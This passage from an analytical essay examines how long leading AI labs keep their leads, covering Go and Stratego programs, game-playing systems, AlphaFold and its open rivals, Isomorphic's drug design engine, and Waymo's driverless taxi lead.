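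| Program | Developers | Date | Computing for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine Art | 13 people at Tencent | Beat a world champion in November 2016 | No figure given |
| AlphaZero | DeepMind | December 2017 | 5,000 of Google's AI chips for several days, about 41 chip-years |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers | From late 2017, over several years | At least ten times as much as KataGo |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook | May 2018 | 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks, 74 processor-years |
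| KataGo | Wu | 2019 | About 27 graphics processors for 19 days, 1.4 processor-years |

All these teams were following a published design. Their costs are good evidence that DeepMind's lead was fragile once the papers were out. They are much weaker evidence of how long a secret AlphaGo would have stayed ahead, because that depends on how long Facebook or Tencent would have taken to think of the same design.

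### Christiano's argument from low investment

Yudkowsky took AlphaGo as a sign that AI can improve in sudden jumps. In a 2021 discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that people could make a lot of progress at Go because "there was extremely little investment" in playing it better. When few people work on a problem, easy improvements remain, and the past rate of progress reflects only a small effort. A newcomer who spends far more than everyone before can make years' worth of progress at once. The same newcomer would gain much less in a field where many well-funded teams have already made the easy improvements.

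Christiano accepted that the jump was large. He put the earlier trend at roughly 200 Elo points a year and AlphaZero at about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or 16 years of progress in about five. Some of the gain came from using more hardware during play, and self-play ratings tend to exaggerate differences between the strongest programs. But his first estimate had also left out part of the gap. Taking all this into account, his best guess was that DeepMind had been about ten years ahead of the trend.

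Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had searched for a measure that made the jump look predictable in hindsight. Christiano answered that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. The trend may still overstate the older programs' progress. Zen had a head start of four stones against a professional in 2012 and still had three in March 2016. These were single games against different opponents, but they suggest that progress had slowed. If so, AlphaGo was even further ahead of what people had reason to expect.

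The researcher Carl Shulman used similar reasoning when he bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he agrees with Christiano about the trend and says DeepMind had increased spending on Go software "enormously", which was a big part of why he made the bet.

Shulman's winning bet is better evidence than an after-the-fact explanation, but it tested only part of the argument. When he bet, he already knew that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, so the largest jump had already happened. He also extrapolated from that version's strength and considered when DeepMind would choose to risk a public match. Either consideration could have led him to the same bet, even if low investment had nothing to do with the jump.

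### Where a field ends

The number of people working on a problem depends on how broadly we define it. Few people were building Go programs in 2015, but many were training neural networks to recognise images, and AlphaGo's networks treated the board as a 19-by-19 image. Similarly, few people were building powered aeroplanes when the Wright brothers flew, but many were working on balloons and airships. If we define the field after seeing a sudden advance, we can nearly always make it small, so the claim that sudden advances happen in small fields becomes almost impossible to disprove.

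Progress should look more uneven in narrow fields than in AI as a whole, because jumps in many small fields average out in a large one. A jump in Go is therefore consistent with smooth progress in AI overall. But if one narrow field turns out to matter far more than the others, a jump there may have large effects even though the broader trend hardly moves.

Christiano also thinks that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In a large field, people notice it and invest before it overtakes the old one, while in a small field nobody may pay attention until it wins. Go fits this only partly. Four of AlphaGo's future authors had already published a network that could predict 55% of players' moves. Facebook's researchers noticed the new approach before it overtook the old one and built on that work, but their two-person project was too small to stop DeepMind from getting far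 ahead.

The number of researchers may also have been small because progress came in jumps, rather than the other way around. If only a rare and difficult idea can improve the results, most researchers will make no progress and choose other problems. More people can contribute usefully when many small improvements are available. In that case, adding people to a small field would produce the next jump sooner but would not necessarily make progress smoother.

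To test Christiano's claim properly, a forecaster would have to fix the task's boundary in advance. They could take an existing measure, such as the Elo rating of Go programs, and count only the people and computing that went into raising it over the past year. They could then look for tasks where a newcomer is spending, for example, ten times as much as everyone else combined. The claim predicts that jumps will be much more common on those tasks than on others. A ten-year jump on a task where several teams were already spending similar amounts would count against it, and so would a series of big newcomers who achieved nothing unusual.

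The same forecaster could use the waiting-time model to predict lead times from the number of teams with similar resources. For Go, information about Zen, Crazy Stone and darkforest was available by late 2015, but it would have been difficult to find out what DeepMind was spending before it announced anything.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces in secret and tries to capture the other's flag. A player can see where the opponent's pieces are, but usually learns what a piece is only when it fights. Each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways. Before 2022, programs had reached only amateur level.

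Hidden information makes self-play less reliable. A program that keeps learning to beat its latest strategy can cycle through strategies, like a player switching from rock to paper to scissors and back. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind dealt with this in its program DeepNash. DeepMind penalised the program for moving too far from a reference strategy, waited for training to settle, made the result the new reference and repeated the process.

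In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on Gravon, the largest online site for Stratego, and ranked third there. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs. DeepNash faced much weaker competition than AlphaGo did, though its margin looks similar. Five of the eight programs came from an Australian university programming contest in 2012, and two others had won computer championships between 2007 and 2010. The DeepNash paper has 34 authors, including a former world champion who advised DeepMind.

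A much smaller team overtook it in 2025. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, a program built by six researchers at Carnegie Mellon, New York University, Stanford and MIT. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom a veteran of the tournament calls the best player ever. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The games took place over three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, while the program did not adapt to him. In August it also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

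Like DeepNash, Ataraxos learns by self-play with a penalty that keeps its strategy from changing too sharply. Sokota and colleagues start with a strong penalty and large changes to the strategy, then reduce both together, so that the program learns quickly at first and its strategy still becomes stable later. Ataraxos also looks ahead during a game, which DeepNash did not. It generates many possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out each possible move from them, and shifts its strategy towards the moves that lead to the best positions.

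Training cost a few thousand dollars. The main run used 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors for a week, and the network that predicts hidden pieces used four of them for another four days. The main run's computing cost was about a five-hundredth of DeepNash's, and it used about a thirtieth as many practice games. Faster software accounts for part of the saving, but the program must also have learned more from each game, because it became stronger with far fewer of them.

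DeepNash's lead in Stratego lasted about three years. The first AlphaGo's lead over Tencent lasted about 13 months, and AlphaGo Zero's lead over Facebook about half that. Far more teams were trying to catch up in Go, so the waiting-time model predicts shorter leads there. But Stratego's hidden pieces also made it a different kind of problem, and the team that ended DeepNash's lead far surpassed it rather than just matching it. We can't tell from two games how much of the difference came from the number of rivals.

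Matching DeepNash in 2022 could still have been expensive, even though Ataraxos later cost little. Sokota and colleagues say the computing for the earlier work cost millions of dollars, which few university groups could have paid. A large company could have afforded it but would have had little to gain, since hardly anyone would pay for a program that plays Stratego.

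## What happens when a result cannot be sold

Few people buy Stratego programs, but companies also avoid pursuing some very valuable results because they could capture too little of that value for themselves.

### When a company enters

A company should enter a contest when

$$p\,A > C$$

where *p* is its chance of being first with a working result, *A* is the appropriable value and *C* is the cost of trying. This is the calculation from Hill and Stein's model with income in place of scientific credit, except that here the runner-up gets nothing.

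A hypothetical method for forecasting river floods three days earlier would save farmers and towns $500 million. Developing it would cost $15 million, with an even chance of success. Anyone who sees the method could copy it, so its developer would earn only $20 million before copies appeared. Even if only one company tried, it would expect to earn $10 million, which is less than the development cost. No company would try, although the expected savings for farmers and towns are $250 million.

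Suppose a patent raises the winner's income to $100 million. If *N* equally good companies try, and the method's chance of working doesn't depend on how many there are, each expects 50/*N* million dollars. With three companies, each expects about $17 million and covers its costs. With four, each would expect $12.5 million, less than its costs, so the fourth should stay out. The appropriable value therefore helps determine the number of rivals, which in the waiting-time model determines how long the winner stays ahead.

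Once somebody has succeeded, the cost of trying usually falls, but there may also be less left to earn.

If companies stay out of a field because nobody would buy the result, we should expect them to stay out even after a famous success. If people benefit but no seller can charge them, as with the floods, companies should enter when one finds a way to charge or when the people who benefit agree to share the cost. If companies have failed to see what a result is worth to them, a convincing demonstration should bring them in quickly.

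A laboratory can still pursue a result it cannot sell if its owner wants something other than sales. AlQuraishi argued in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that DeepMind was valuable to Google as an intellectual core that feeds into the rest of the company, rather than as a source of immediate products. For an owner with that aim, a win at Go can be worth its cost, at least if its laboratory is the first to achieve it.

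### StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II and Dota 2 earn money for their publishers, but neither DeepMind nor OpenAI owned the game it worked on or had an obvious way to charge for a program that played it well.

OpenAI stopped soon after its win. It had announced that the April 2019 match would be OpenAI Five's last live event, and afterwards it let the public play against the program online for a few days. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the more than 7,000 games. OpenAI did not add the other 100 heroes. Berner and colleagues also used what they had learned to train a new version from scratch. It took two months and about a fifth of the computing, and it beat the original in 98% of games. Although the result now took much less computing to reproduce, no other laboratory has publicly shown a Dota 2 program that beats professional teams.

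More teams followed AlphaStar. The Chinese company Tencent already had a StarCraft II team, and *TStarBots* (2018) describes its early program. After a day or two of training on 3,840 CPUs and one graphics processor, the program won more than 70% of its games against the game's hardest built-in opponent, which cheats. The team adopted a similar training method after AlphaStar and published *TStarBot-X* (2020) 13 months after DeepMind's result.

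*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) lists other successors to AlphaStar. TStarBot-X and SCC did well against players in the game's top two leagues, and ROA-Star had impressive results against professionals. DI-star is small enough for people to run at home. DeepMind did not release the version of AlphaStar that had reached the top league, so these programs could not play it, and nobody knows exactly when its lead ended. DeepMind had meanwhile turned to AlphaStar Unplugged, a project on learning from recorded human games.

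Outside teams could earn little from either game, so the difference in interest may have come from the cost. In 2017 DeepMind and StarCraft's publisher, Blizzard, released a research interface and a large collection of recorded games. The recordings mattered because, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), AlphaStar reached the top league only when its training began with human games. But self-play was still expensive. One AlphaStar run lasted 14 days and used 16 of Google's AI chips for each of the many programs that trained against one another.

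Tencent worked on a technical problem similar to OpenAI's, but it could use the solution in a product it already sold. It owns Honor of Kings, a mobile game in which two teams of five heroes fight much as they do in Dota 2, and its income from the game depends on people continuing to play. A capable program can replace a player who drops out, give a beginner an opponent of the right strength, or play thousands of games with a new hero to check that the hero isn't too strong. By late 2020, Tencent had a program that beat professionals at Honor of Kings with a choice of 40 heroes, more than twice as many as OpenAI Five could use.

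### Why drug companies left protein structure to others

Drugs work by attaching to proteins, so drug companies seemed to have a strong reason to work on predicting protein shapes. When DeepMind won CASP in 2018 with about ten researchers, AlQuraishi harshly criticised the drug companies for their absence. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* he wrote that the industry had spent "virtually no resources" on the problem. Some companies had private collections of protein structures that rivalled or exceeded the public archive for certain protein families. He compared the situation to technology companies ignoring image recognition until a drug company entered that field's main contest and beat everyone.

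He contrasted protein prediction with Go, which had few researchers and no direct applications. Dozens of academic groups worked on protein prediction, and it had an obvious connection to medicine, so he thought the companies had failed to see its value.

Merck and Novartis took different approaches, according to a New York Times article that Tony (2019) excerpted in *DeepMind Artificial Intelligence Program Wins World Cup of Biochemical Research!* Merck was not working on protein folding because its researchers thought any effect on its business was years away. It was using machine learning for other steps in drug discovery, and Juan Alvarez, who led its computational chemistry, said the company had many "other dots" to connect. Jeremy Jenkins of Novartis said his company was adopting the new methods but compared the process to turning a big ship.

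By 2020 AlQuraishi accepted much of the commercial argument. Most of the cost of a drug comes late in its development, when researchers study what it does in a living body, and even instant knowledge of every protein's shape would not change that. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 system, predicted the shapes of proteins on their own, but a chemist usually needs to see the protein with a drug molecule attached, often in finer detail than AlphaFold 2 could provide. AlQuraishi explained that his 2018 complaint had been about fundamental problems rather than immediate applications. He thought drug companies should work on such problems to attract the best researchers, especially in machine learning.

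IndustryWeek's *Google AI Could Challenge Big Pharma in Drug Discovery* (2019) cites an estimate that a large company spends more than $2.5 billion to bring one new medicine to patients, and reports that only a tenth of the treatments that enter human trials reach the pharmacy. If a company spent $2 million of that on finding the shape of its target protein, a perfect, free prediction would save less than 0.1% of the total. A method that halved the number of failed trials would be worth far more. In BioCentury's *How Derek Lowe made a blog about drug development popular* (2024), Lowe, a longtime industry chemist, said that the hardest problems are choosing which protein to target and anticipating whether a drug will be toxic to people, and that AI is least able to help with those.

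Venture capitalists put $1.08 billion into AI drug-discovery start-ups in 2018, up from $237 million in 2016, according to IndustryWeek. So investors had noticed AI before AlphaFold's first win, although large drug companies may have been slower.

Drug companies seem to have stayed out of structure prediction mainly because they could not capture its value, at least for proteins on their own. If they had just overlooked the field, DeepMind's win in 2018 should have changed their minds, yet two years later AlQuraishi still found most of the exciting work in start-ups, with only some large companies beginning to see the value of basic research. They also lost little by staying out, because DeepMind made AlphaFold 2 free, at first for non-commercial use only and later under a more open licence. AlQuraishi may still have been right that the companies undervalued the talent such research would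 have brought them, but that is much harder to measure.

### Catching up with AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

DeepMind said little about how AlphaFold 2 worked when it won CASP in late 2020. Its two talks after the 2018 round had contained enough detail for many groups to reproduce the earlier method, but AlQuraishi complained that the 2020 talk "barely resembled a methods talk". Baker's group still built RoseTTAFold, which approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy about seven months later. DeepMind published its full methods in July 2021, as Workman (2021) notes in *Reflecting on DeepMind’s AlphaFold artificial intelligence success*, and also released the program.

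DeepMind did not release AlphaFold 2's training code or some of its training data. AlQuraishi and two colleagues started the OpenFold project to recreate them. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, OpenFold used four million hours of donated computing to prepare comparisons between related proteins, one of the system's main inputs. The project largely reproduced AlphaFold 2 with its first training run and released its version on 22 June 2022.

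AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced in May 2024, was closer to what drug companies needed because it could predict the shape of a protein together with other molecules, including possible drugs. DeepMind published a paper about the method but let outsiders use the model only through a website, with a daily limit. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code and, on request, the trained model, but did not allow commercial use.

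Several teams had built similar systems by then.

| System | Developer | Release | Time since DeepMind's result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | University of Washington | Mid-2021 | About 7 months | Somewhat below AlphaFold 2 |
| OpenFold | Academic project | June 2022 | 19 months | Close to AlphaFold 2 |
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | Just under 4 months | Similar to AlphaFold 3 on common types of molecule |
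| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | September 2024 | 4 months | 77% on a test with drug-like molecules, against 76% for AlphaFold 3 |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | 6 months | Similar to AlphaFold 3 on its developers' tests |
| Protenix | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | Technical report in January 2025 | 8 months | Similar to AlphaFold 3 on its developers' tests |
| OpenFold3-preview | Academic project | October 2025 | 17 months | An early version, weaker on some tasks |

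IntuitionLabs' *Comparing AI Biology Foundation Models* gives the figure for Chai-1 on a test called PoseBusters. The original version of the test had 428 proteins, each with a small molecule attached. A prediction counts as correct if it places the small molecule, on average, within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position.

A model that matches another on one test can still trail it on others. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) found AlphaFold 3 still better than the Boltz models at predicting the proteins themselves. AlQuraishi told Understanding AI that different kinds of prediction often trade off against each other, so a change that improves predictions for drug molecules may worsen others.

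Antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise invaders, are a good example, and many modern medicines are antibodies. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (Hua, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several models could predict where an antibody attaches to its target, using 164 recently published structures. Chai-1 was right 16.7% of the time, OpenFold3 21.9%, Boltz-1 25.0% and a later version of Protenix 50.0%. A team's model could therefore match AlphaFold 3 within months at placing drug molecules and still be far behind other models on antibodies.

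### Commercial rivals or published methods?

Rivals matched much of AlphaFold 3 sooner than they had matched AlphaFold 2. Commercial competition may have helped, since companies built several of the new systems, but the teams copying AlphaFold 3 also had more information. They had DeepMind's detailed paper from the beginning, as well as AlphaFold 2's code and several years of experience with it. Baker's group had earlier had to work without a full description of AlphaFold 2.

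OpenFold came out 11 months after AlphaFold 2's methods were published, and Chai-1 came out four months after AlphaFold 3's. Even this comparison exaggerates the effect of commercial incentives, because most scientists could use AlphaFold 2 itself and had no urgent need for a copy, whereas AlphaFold 3's licence kept drug companies from using it in their work.

It is fairer to compare teams that all started from the AlphaFold 3 paper. Baidu and Chai Discovery took about four months, and a university laboratory took six. Commercial backing may have saved a couple of months, but it was not essential. OpenFold took much longer, partly because it also recreated a large dataset in order to publish it. The dataset was part of AlphaFold 3's training data and consisted of tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's predictions. AlQuraishi estimated its cost at about $15 million.

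HelixFold3 and Chai-1 also appeared before DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code, so a well-equipped team could build a rival from the paper. The code mattered more for teams that wanted to improve on AlphaFold without training their own model. In the 2024 CASP round, the best groups at predicting complexes of several proteins beat the standard version of AlphaFold, largely by using it more skilfully. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* describes how they improved its inputs, left out parts of some proteins, generated huge numbers of predictions and picked the best. In the 2026 round, a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places, including overall accuracy on single proteins. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that the team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among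 their answers.

Commercial interest probably affected how many teams took part more than how fast each one worked. It also helped to pay for OpenFold, which drug companies funded from 2022 in return for early access and a say in its priorities, although OpenFold would release the models to everyone. Because they funded it jointly, no single company had to pay the full cost of a result that all its competitors could use. By late 2025 the project had used about $17 million of donated computing. Split among 37 members, that would be roughly $460,000 each, which Understanding AI considers cheaper than licensing a model from a supplier such as Isomorphic.

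### Isomorphic's closed system

The prospect of income also gave DeepMind a reason to reveal less. Pushmeet Kohli told Nature that the company had to balance scientists' access to AlphaFold 3 against Isomorphic's plans to develop drugs. AlQuraishi had predicted in 2020 that the commercial possibilities would lead DeepMind to work seriously on how proteins interact with small molecules, and that some of the work might be "entirely locked up from view".

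In February 2026, Isomorphic announced its drug design engine, IsoDDE, and published a 27-page report of results but did not explain how the system works. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of a test in which the proteins and drug molecules differ greatly from the training examples. Dubach, in *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, puts the figures at 50% and about 23%. On antibodies, IsoDDE made 2.3 times as many highly accurate predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, the leading open model from MIT.

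AlQuraishi called IsoDDE an advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. The results with unfamiliar drug molecules impressed him most, and he thought Isomorphic must have done something new to get them. Open models had nearly matched AlphaFold 3 by then, so IsoDDE reopened the gap.

The gap may last longer if it came from private data, which rivals would find hard to replace. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to get access to drug companies' private structures, and that outsiders couldn't tell how much any such data had helped. Gabriele Corso, one of Boltz-2's developers, doubted that private data had been essential, because his own team was still making gains with public data.

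The antibody results support Corso. Five months after Isomorphic's announcement, Hua and colleagues released OpenDDE, an open model that was right on 66.4% of the antibody structures in their test, compared with 51.0% for the next best open model. They say it is as accurate as IsoDDE, although their own progress graph still shows a small gap. They couldn't run IsoDDE themselves, so they relied on Isomorphic's published figures.

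Much of OpenDDE's improvement seems to have come from scale. Its developers tripled the width of the central part of AlphaFold 3's design, which required about nine times as much computing in that part, and found that accuracy on antibodies generally rose with more training. The whole run took 414,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is a little over $800,000, which many companies could afford. Isomorphic's lead on antibodies therefore looks fairly cheap to close, even without access to its methods.

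Hua and colleagues do not claim a similar result for drug molecules. They focused on interactions between proteins, and noticed that a model's accuracy on those did little to predict how well it would place small molecules. So OpenDDE doesn't show that anyone has caught up on the task that most impressed AlQuraishi. Isomorphic has also built other versions of IsoDDE for itself and its partners, so the February figures may understate its current lead.

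In 2019 Merck expected any benefit from protein folding to be years away, and by November 2026 Isomorphic Labs' drug candidates had still not entered clinical trials. Investors evidently expect the technology to be valuable, because the company raised another $5 billion that month (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Its partnerships with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson could bring in more than $4 billion, but most of that depends on the drugs succeeding.

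## Advantages that would win against many rivals

Drug companies mostly stayed out of protein structure prediction, but academic scientists had been working on it for decades. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi estimated that these scientists numbered in the low hundreds, while DeepMind's team had about ten people. If ten people can beat a few hundred specialists in a contest in the specialists' own field, they probably have some kind of capability advantage.

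### AlphaFold's margins

DeepMind's first win was unusual but not overwhelming. AlphaFold's lead on the hardest proteins in 2018 was only about 6 points, and it made the best prediction for about a third of the targets. AlQuraishi compared the results with average progress over the preceding few rounds. The runner-up, an automatic server from Yang Zhang's group, had improved by about as much as the field normally did in two years, and AlphaFold led it by roughly that amount. Academic groups had made an equally large improvement between 2014 and 2016, but it received little press coverage.

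In 2020, Jumper put AlphaFold's lead on the hardest proteins at 25 points. AlphaFold's median score that year was 92.4, and it made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, according to *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a typical error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of a protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so the next best method was typically wrong by two atoms' width and AlphaFold by less than one.

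CASP's assessors also score each team by adding up how many standard deviations its predictions are above the average entry. *Before and after AlphaFold2* reports that AlphaFold scored 68.3 on the harder targets in 2018, against 48.2 for second place. In 2020 the scores were 244.0 and 92.1, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. The ratio between first and second place rose from about 1.4 to 2.6, though the two rounds had different targets.

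This growth is better evidence of a capability advantage than either win alone, because DeepMind's rivals had its 2018 methods by then. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a doctoral student's report from the 2020 meeting, says that Zhang's group, like Baker's, had combined many of AlphaFold's ideas with its own long-established folding program. Baker's system outperformed the 2018 AlphaFold despite using a smaller network. If DeepMind had won in 2018 only because it knew something the others didn't, its lead should have shrunk once they knew it too. AlQuraishi had half expected it to shrink. He warned in 2018 that people might be too optimistic about further progress, since DeepMind's entry into the field could happen only once.

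### Ideas

The main idea behind the 2018 system was a way to use uncertain distances. Related proteins in different species have slightly different chains. When two units touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes together with a mutation in the other, so a program can compare many related chains to estimate which units are close together. Most groups predicted only whether each pair of units was in contact, then gave those predictions to a separate program that folded the chain.

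DeepMind and Jinbo Xu, a computational biologist in Chicago, independently moved from predicting contacts to predicting distances. Xu's method kept only the most likely distance for each pair, while AlphaFold kept the probabilities of all of them. If a network gives a 60% chance that two units are 6 ångströms apart and a 40% chance that they are 12 apart, Xu's method uses 6. AlphaFold could still end up with 12 if more certain predictions about other pairs ruled out 6. DeepMind's team turned the probabilities into a smooth score and adjusted the chain in small steps until the score stopped improving. It had tried more complicated ways of folding the chain, and discovered only halfway through the contest that this simple one was enough.

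*AlphaFold @ CASP13* attributes about half of the 2018 improvement to ideas like these and half to the engineering of the network that predicted the distances. This split is a rough guess by AlQuraishi, a competitor. He predicted from it that academic groups should improve substantially fairly soon, and Baker's system proved him right.

The 2020 system had many more new parts. Jumper and colleagues let the network work directly on the related chains rather than on a statistical summary of them, and had it produce the finished shape instead of a table of distances. Because two units that are both close to a third can't be far from each other, they also designed the network to repeatedly update each pair using the other two sides of such triangles. They then used a trained network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores,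 and trained a new network on those as well as the experimental data.

DeepMind's researchers tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them and measuring how much accuracy it lost. Many parts contributed, and *Starting at Go* says their effects largely add up to the whole improvement. A rival that had thought of one or two of them would therefore have closed only a fraction of the gap.

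Several rivals had thought of one or two of these ingredients. AlQuraishi and a separate team that included John Ingraham had each built a program that predicted a protein's finished shape from its chain in a single trained system, two years before AlphaFold did so at CASP. Neither program made full use of related chains, which AlQuraishi later thought may have been a strategic mistake. His group had also spent two years on networks suited to objects that can face in any direction, but the computing those networks needed had slowed the group down. Outsiders had a good share of the ingredients, but only DeepMind had combined enough of them.

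### Engineers and coordination

Combining so many parts takes people who can write and test a lot of software. According to *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlphaFold's success probably owed much to the team's ability to train large networks, and academic laboratories had almost no research engineers on competitive salaries. *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* describes AlphaFold's 2018 network as having 220 blocks of layers and 21 million adjustable numbers. Its designers listed that depth among the reasons for its accuracy. Baker's group then did better with a smaller network, which suggests that engineers were more important for finding a good design than for using one that somebody else had found.

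University groups also lose experienced people. Students and junior researchers leave after a few years, as they should, because a university's main job is to train them. DeepMind's researchers could stay in the same job for years and had few administrative duties.

AlQuraishi thought the key factor in 2020, apart from the individual people, was how DeepMind organised them. The team's summary of its method named 18 joint first authors. Young academics need results that people will associate with them personally, so 18 of them would rarely agree to share credit for one. Because of the contest, groups also tended to guard their discoveries for up to two years, until the next results came out, whereas DeepMind's researchers could presumably share theirs with each other the same week.

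This secrecy may be why academic scientists lost the 2018 contest. Xu had good distance predictions but a simple folding program, while Zhang had a sophisticated folding program but still used contacts instead of distances. AlQuraishi believed the two groups together knew enough to build a system that might have rivalled AlphaFold. He called the idea highly speculative, and elsewhere guessed that combining the two methods was worth about half a normal round of progress. Since AlphaFold was about one round ahead of Zhang's server, the combination might have closed only half the gap.

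By the 2020 contest, Baker's and Zhang's groups each had both a modern distance predictor and a strong folding program, but they still finished far behind. So poor coordination between academic groups could explain much of DeepMind's first lead but less of its second, unless the groups also had other pieces of the new design that they hadn't shared.

AlQuraishi thought the particular people on the team mattered more than its organisation. Even within DeepMind, he thought, a different set of people would probably have had a different result. He may be right, but this is hard to check from a single project.

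### Computing and data

Jumper and colleagues trained the 2020 network on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, the TPU v3. The main stage took about a week and the fine-tuning another four days. They did this more than once, first training a preliminary network to produce the extra examples and then five final versions.

The Oxford Protein Informatics Group report estimates that repeating the training on rented machines would have cost between $25,000 and $200,000. But that covers only the final design, and the report guesses that the whole project, including the experiments that led to the design, cost several million dollars. Even the best-funded academic groups in the field could not have afforded this, though Microsoft or Tencent easily could have.

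Baker's and Zhang's groups told the meeting that they had trained their networks on about four graphics processors for a couple of weeks. DeepMind had the equivalent of 25 to 50 times as many. An experiment that kept four processors busy for a month would have taken DeepMind about a day. Running such experiments one after another for the two years between contests, an academic group could try 24 designs and DeepMind 600 to 1,200. The comparison is crude, since nobody can think of a good new design every day, but it shows how more computing power can produce what later looks like an advantage in ideas. Similarly, AlQuraishi thought the final ideas in 2018 were simple, but doubted that the team would have found them without being able to try so many others.

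Data contributed much less to the gap between the teams. DeepMind trained on the public Protein Data Bank. Its 2020 system also used a very large new collection of related chains, but this was public too, and several other CASP teams used it. When Jumper and colleagues repeated their predictions without this collection, average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. It fell by 6.1 points when they also removed a second public collection, so the system needed data of this kind, but its rivals could get the same data.

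DeepMind's advantage over academic groups therefore seems to have come mostly from having many capable people work on one design, with enough computing to test their ideas quickly. A large company can supply both the people and the computing. AlphaFold is good evidence that such a team can beat many small groups, but much weaker evidence that DeepMind would have beaten five other companies that had each put thirty people on the problem.

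### Why counting teams overstates competition

Even the number of competitors in 2020 is uncertain. CASP's organisers counted about 100 teams, while Jumper and colleagues counted 146 entries, presumably because some laboratories entered more than one method. We can't tell from either number how many teams could have produced something like AlphaFold.

Imagine that an advance requires three separate ideas, and that each of 30 small groups has a 10% chance of finding any one of them in the next two years. The chance that a particular group finds all three is one in a thousand. The chance that at least one of the 30 groups does so is

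$$1 - (1 - 0.1^3)^{30} \approx 3\%$$

If the groups told each other everything, it would be enough for somebody to find each idea, and the chance would be

$$(1 - 0.9^{30})^3 \approx 88\%$$

A single larger team with a 50% chance of finding each idea would succeed 12.5% of the time. It would be about four times as likely to succeed as all 30 secretive groups together, but only a seventh as likely as the same groups working openly.

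In the waiting-time model also, a hundred rivals that each finish at a rate of 0.002 per year threaten the lead no more than one rival with a rate of 0.2. In either case, the leader can expect to stay ahead for 5 years. Three rivals at 0.2 each would cut the expected lead to 20 months.

A field can look crowded and still have few active rivals. This weakens the case that the leading team in protein prediction had a capability advantage, because a team doesn't need to be exceptional to beat a hundred others that are each too small to finish the job. A lead that lasted against rich companies competing for a valuable prize would be better evidence of such an advantage.

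### Waymo's lead in driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 a week in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*). By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It operates in 13 areas of the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

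Waymo's closest American rival seems to be Tesla. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) compares how far the two companies' cars drove without anyone supervising from inside. Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week between April and June 2026, while Tesla's best week, as of late October, was 558,000. In each of its three largest markets, Waymo drove more than Tesla did in the whole country. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, declared victory after Tesla drove 438,000 miles in one week in Austin, Texas, compared with Waymo's weekly average there of 406,000, but the Waymo figure was about four months old.

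We can turn this margin into a rough lead time. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that about 52% of Waymo's miles in California carry a passenger and that the average ride is 4.25 miles. If Tesla's service is similar, it gave about 68,000 rides in its best week. If Waymo grew at a steady rate between May 2023 and April 2025, it reached 68,000 rides a week in about July 2024, which puts Tesla a little over two years behind. This estimate compares the size of the two services, and the company with more cars doesn't necessarily have the better driving system.

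Low investment by rivals can't easily explain a lead of this kind. Tesla is a very large company, and Amazon owns another competitor, Zoox, which has launched a service in Las Vegas. InsideEVs' *Who's Winning The Robotaxi Race?* (2026) also covers news from Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the driving-software company Wayve. Charging for the result is also easy, since passengers pay for each ride. At an assumed fare of $20, half a million rides a week would bring in about $520 million a year. Waymo may still be unprofitable, but its rivals evidently expect the market to be worth a great deal.

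### Waymo's safety record and setbacks

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death (about 3 instead of about 58).

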